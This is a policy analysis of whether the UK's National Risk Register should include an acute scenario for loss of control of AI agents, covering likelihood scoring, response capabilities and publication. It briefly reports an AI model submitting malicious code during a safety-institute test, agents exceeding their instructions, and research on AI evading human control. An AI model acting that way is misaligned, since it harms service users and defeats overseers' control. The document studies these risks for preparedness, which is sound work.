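Much of the support for a public, scored AI scenario comes from people who have asked for something close to it. Mohamed's question does not show that he wants one. CLTR published proposals for AI emergencies in September 2025, which the law firm Burges Salmon has summarised. For a future AI bill, CLTR recommended a preparedness framework modelled on the UK's approach to biological security, with regular tests of the national response involving leading AI companies, and strong legal powers to direct those companies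 during an acute incident.

Siân Berry, the MP for Brighton Pavilion, has called for new entries in the register that explicitly cover the acute risks of hostile states interfering in the UK's digital systems (Berry, 2026). She was concerned about dependence on foreign technology, which the government handles as a chronic problem, as it does AI. Her reasoning could also apply to AI, since planners need an entry for a sudden emergency even when a slow problem produces it.

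The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* explains that a risk with an entry in the register gets an owner in government, and that departments and local resilience forums use the classified assessment to write response plans and build capabilities. A scenario for AI agents would therefore make one department responsible for the risk and show everyone else how large an incident to prepare for, whereas classing AI as a chronic risk does neither.

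### Can an AI incident be a discrete event?

The test of whether something is a discrete event applies to the incident rather than the technology involved. Neither AI nor digital technology as a whole is a discrete event, yet the register now has a scenario for the sudden failure of digital technology.

The boundary between acute and chronic risks has also moved. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the new entry on democratic interference, which covers attacks on election infrastructure but also "deterioration of the online information space". Such deterioration is very gradual, and disinformation was on the government's list of chronic risks in 2025. Officials can evidently write loss-of-control scenarios too, since the AI risk register contains some.

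Small incidents have already happened. During a July 2026 test by the AI Security Institute, an AI model submitted malicious code to a real software project, though the institute says no harm resulted (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). This shows that an AI incident can have a start, a target and an end, but not that one could be large enough for the register.

A better objection is that loss of control covers very different situations. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades scenarios by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). It uses three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

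How long the agents keep running matters most. If people can stop them after hours or days, the incident looks like other emergencies, but a list of response capabilities is of little use if nobody can stop them. A retiring member of the House of Lords, writing for the defence think tank RUSI, compared the threat from superintelligent AI to nuclear war and proposed banning the technology.

A workable entry would therefore have to describe a bounded scenario. For example, AI agents used by several hospitals or utilities might act beyond their instructions and disrupt services until the operators isolated them. Such an entry would leave out the outcomes that worry some people most, but the register's method already excludes highly unlikely extremes.

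### Can anyone estimate its likelihood?

The UK government divides the register's risks into malicious threats, from actors "who seek to do us harm", and non-malicious ones such as accidents. If a criminal directs an AI agent to attack a hospital, the risk is malicious. If the agent causes the harm by exceeding its instructions, there is no human attacker, and the event would presumably count as an accident. The classification matters because assessors estimate the likelihood of malicious risks over two years, using intent, capability and vulnerability, and the likelihood of other risks over five.

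Assessors could adapt the method for malicious risks by replacing intent with propensity, meaning how readily a model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. Narayan wrote in March that the AI Security Institute was researching both propensity and the capabilities that could help AI evade human control. Vulnerability, such as that of a hospital's systems, is a familiar subject whether a person or an AI exploits it.

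The two-year period also suits AI better, because AI changes at least as quickly as malicious threats. The table shows the difference this makes for a hypothetical incident with a 1.5% chance of happening in the first year.

| Chance in later years | Over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| stays at 1.5% | 3% (score 3) | 7% (score 4) |
| doubles every year | 4.5% (score 3) | 40% (score 5) |

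The score is 3 over two years whether or not the danger grows, but over five years it depends heavily on a guess about how fast AI will change. A two-year estimate would need frequent revision, but risk owners already revise their estimates on a rolling basis.

A harder problem is that there are few past incidents on which to base an estimate. Any figure would rest largely on judgement, and publishing it in an official register would make it look more certain than it was. Yet the register already includes some very uncertain entries. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the likelihood of a digital outage ranges from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. The UK government also puts the likelihood of a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, "disease X", at 5% to 25%, although it can draw on a long history of other pandemics for that estimate.

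The government is considering how organisations could identify and report near misses, which are incidents that almost caused serious harm. Counting them would still not be enough to estimate the chance of a disaster, because nobody knows how many near misses occur for each disaster. But the reports would show whether the problem was growing and which safeguards had failed.

The government could also publish a scenario without a score, as it did for two war scenarios in 2025. The Government Office for Science has already developed five scenarios for AI's longer-term future to help officials test their policies (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). The difficulty of estimating likelihood is a good reason not to publish a precise number, but it shouldn't stop the government from describing an emergency.

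### Would general response capabilities be enough?

The government plans for consequences that different emergencies share, using stockpiles and expert response teams, and this approach partly suits AI emergencies. If a hospital's computers shut down, patients need care before anyone knows why, and a plan that depended on knowing the cause would fail whenever the cause was unclear.

On 12 October 2026, however, the government announced measures that are hard to reconcile with relying on general capabilities alone. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a major incident involving AI agents could play out "quicker and wider" than the ones governments are designed to handle. The Cabinet Office said meeting this challenge "will require the development of new expertise and capabilities".

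In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, Narayan (2026) promised a specialist capability for such incidents. He said officials would have to work out quickly what had happened, limit the danger and help anyone harmed. General capabilities are well suited to helping people, but the other two tasks need people who understand how the agents work, where they are running and how to cut off their access.

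They may also need help from the company that built the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. That goodwill has given the institute access to models, and in October Narayan reported that it was testing the latest ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But CLTR wanted a power to give orders during an emergency, which access for testing before release does not provide.

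The October measures lend some support to the 2026 edition's approach. The government extended a programme that uses AI to strengthen its cyber defences, after two pilots found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments. Addressing those vulnerabilities helps against any attacker. The government was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to protect essential services from AI cyber attacks and loss of control.

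The work on agents goes further, because it treats an AI incident as an emergency that needs its own response. This supports the main premise of the case for a separate scenario but does not settle it. The government announced no such scenario and described its plans as first steps, and officials could build the new capability without changing the register.

A scenario would still help the government build the right capabilities. It normally tests them against worst-case scenarios, and a team cannot know whether it is big enough until someone specifies how many services fail and for how long. Responsibility is also split among the Cabinet Office, the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, while an AI taskforce under Lord Vallance leads the wider work for the prime minister. An entry in the classified assessment would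 have a single lead department, but it could provide both that and the scenario without being made public.

### Is an unpublished register enough?

The government has good reasons to keep some of the detail private. A precise account of how an AI agent could disable a water company might help somebody do it. Local planners also have little use for technical information about AI models, because specialists in central government would have to deal with the agents. Councils need to know that the water might stop, and the register already includes that risk.

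The guide lists example priorities for each of England's local resilience forums. Nottinghamshire and Gloucestershire include cyber security, and Thames Valley includes growing reliance on technology, but none mentions AI. These are only examples, so the omission is weak evidence that local planners have overlooked AI. It could equally mean that they see AI as a matter for central government.

The case for publication is stronger for businesses and organisations that run essential services. They decide which agents to use and what those agents can access, and their staff may be the first to notice something wrong. If the government introduces near-miss reporting, they will need to know what it considers a dangerous incident, which they cannot learn from an unpublished AI risk register.

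They also have to make sense of warnings that seem to conflict. *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'* (Stan, 2026) reported Narayan's warning that public bodies and firms were not ready for such a breach. The register rates its cyber scenarios "highly unlikely". Both can be true, because a breach can be serious without being nearly as bad as the register's worst case. But a firm needs a public description of the AI scenario, including its scale, to work out which warning applies to it.

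Berry similarly complains that secrecy about how the government is dealing with chronic risks has held back public debate on digital dependence. She accepts that some of the analysis may need to stay secret, but not all of it. The government can publish risks without revealing everything, because it groups sensitive scores and leaves out details. The Cabinet Office (2023) said it had withheld highly sensitive information in only a small number of cases, and the 2026 guide describes the register as "transparent by default".

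The government could publish a version of the AI risk register without adding a new entry to the National Risk Register. In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency published its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)*, which covers the likelihood and impact of selected health threats over five years in more detail than the National Risk Register does. A public AI risk register could do the same for AI. It would give firms a scenario to plan against, but unless AI were also added to the classified assessment, no department would have to take responsibility for the risk or test the country's response to it.
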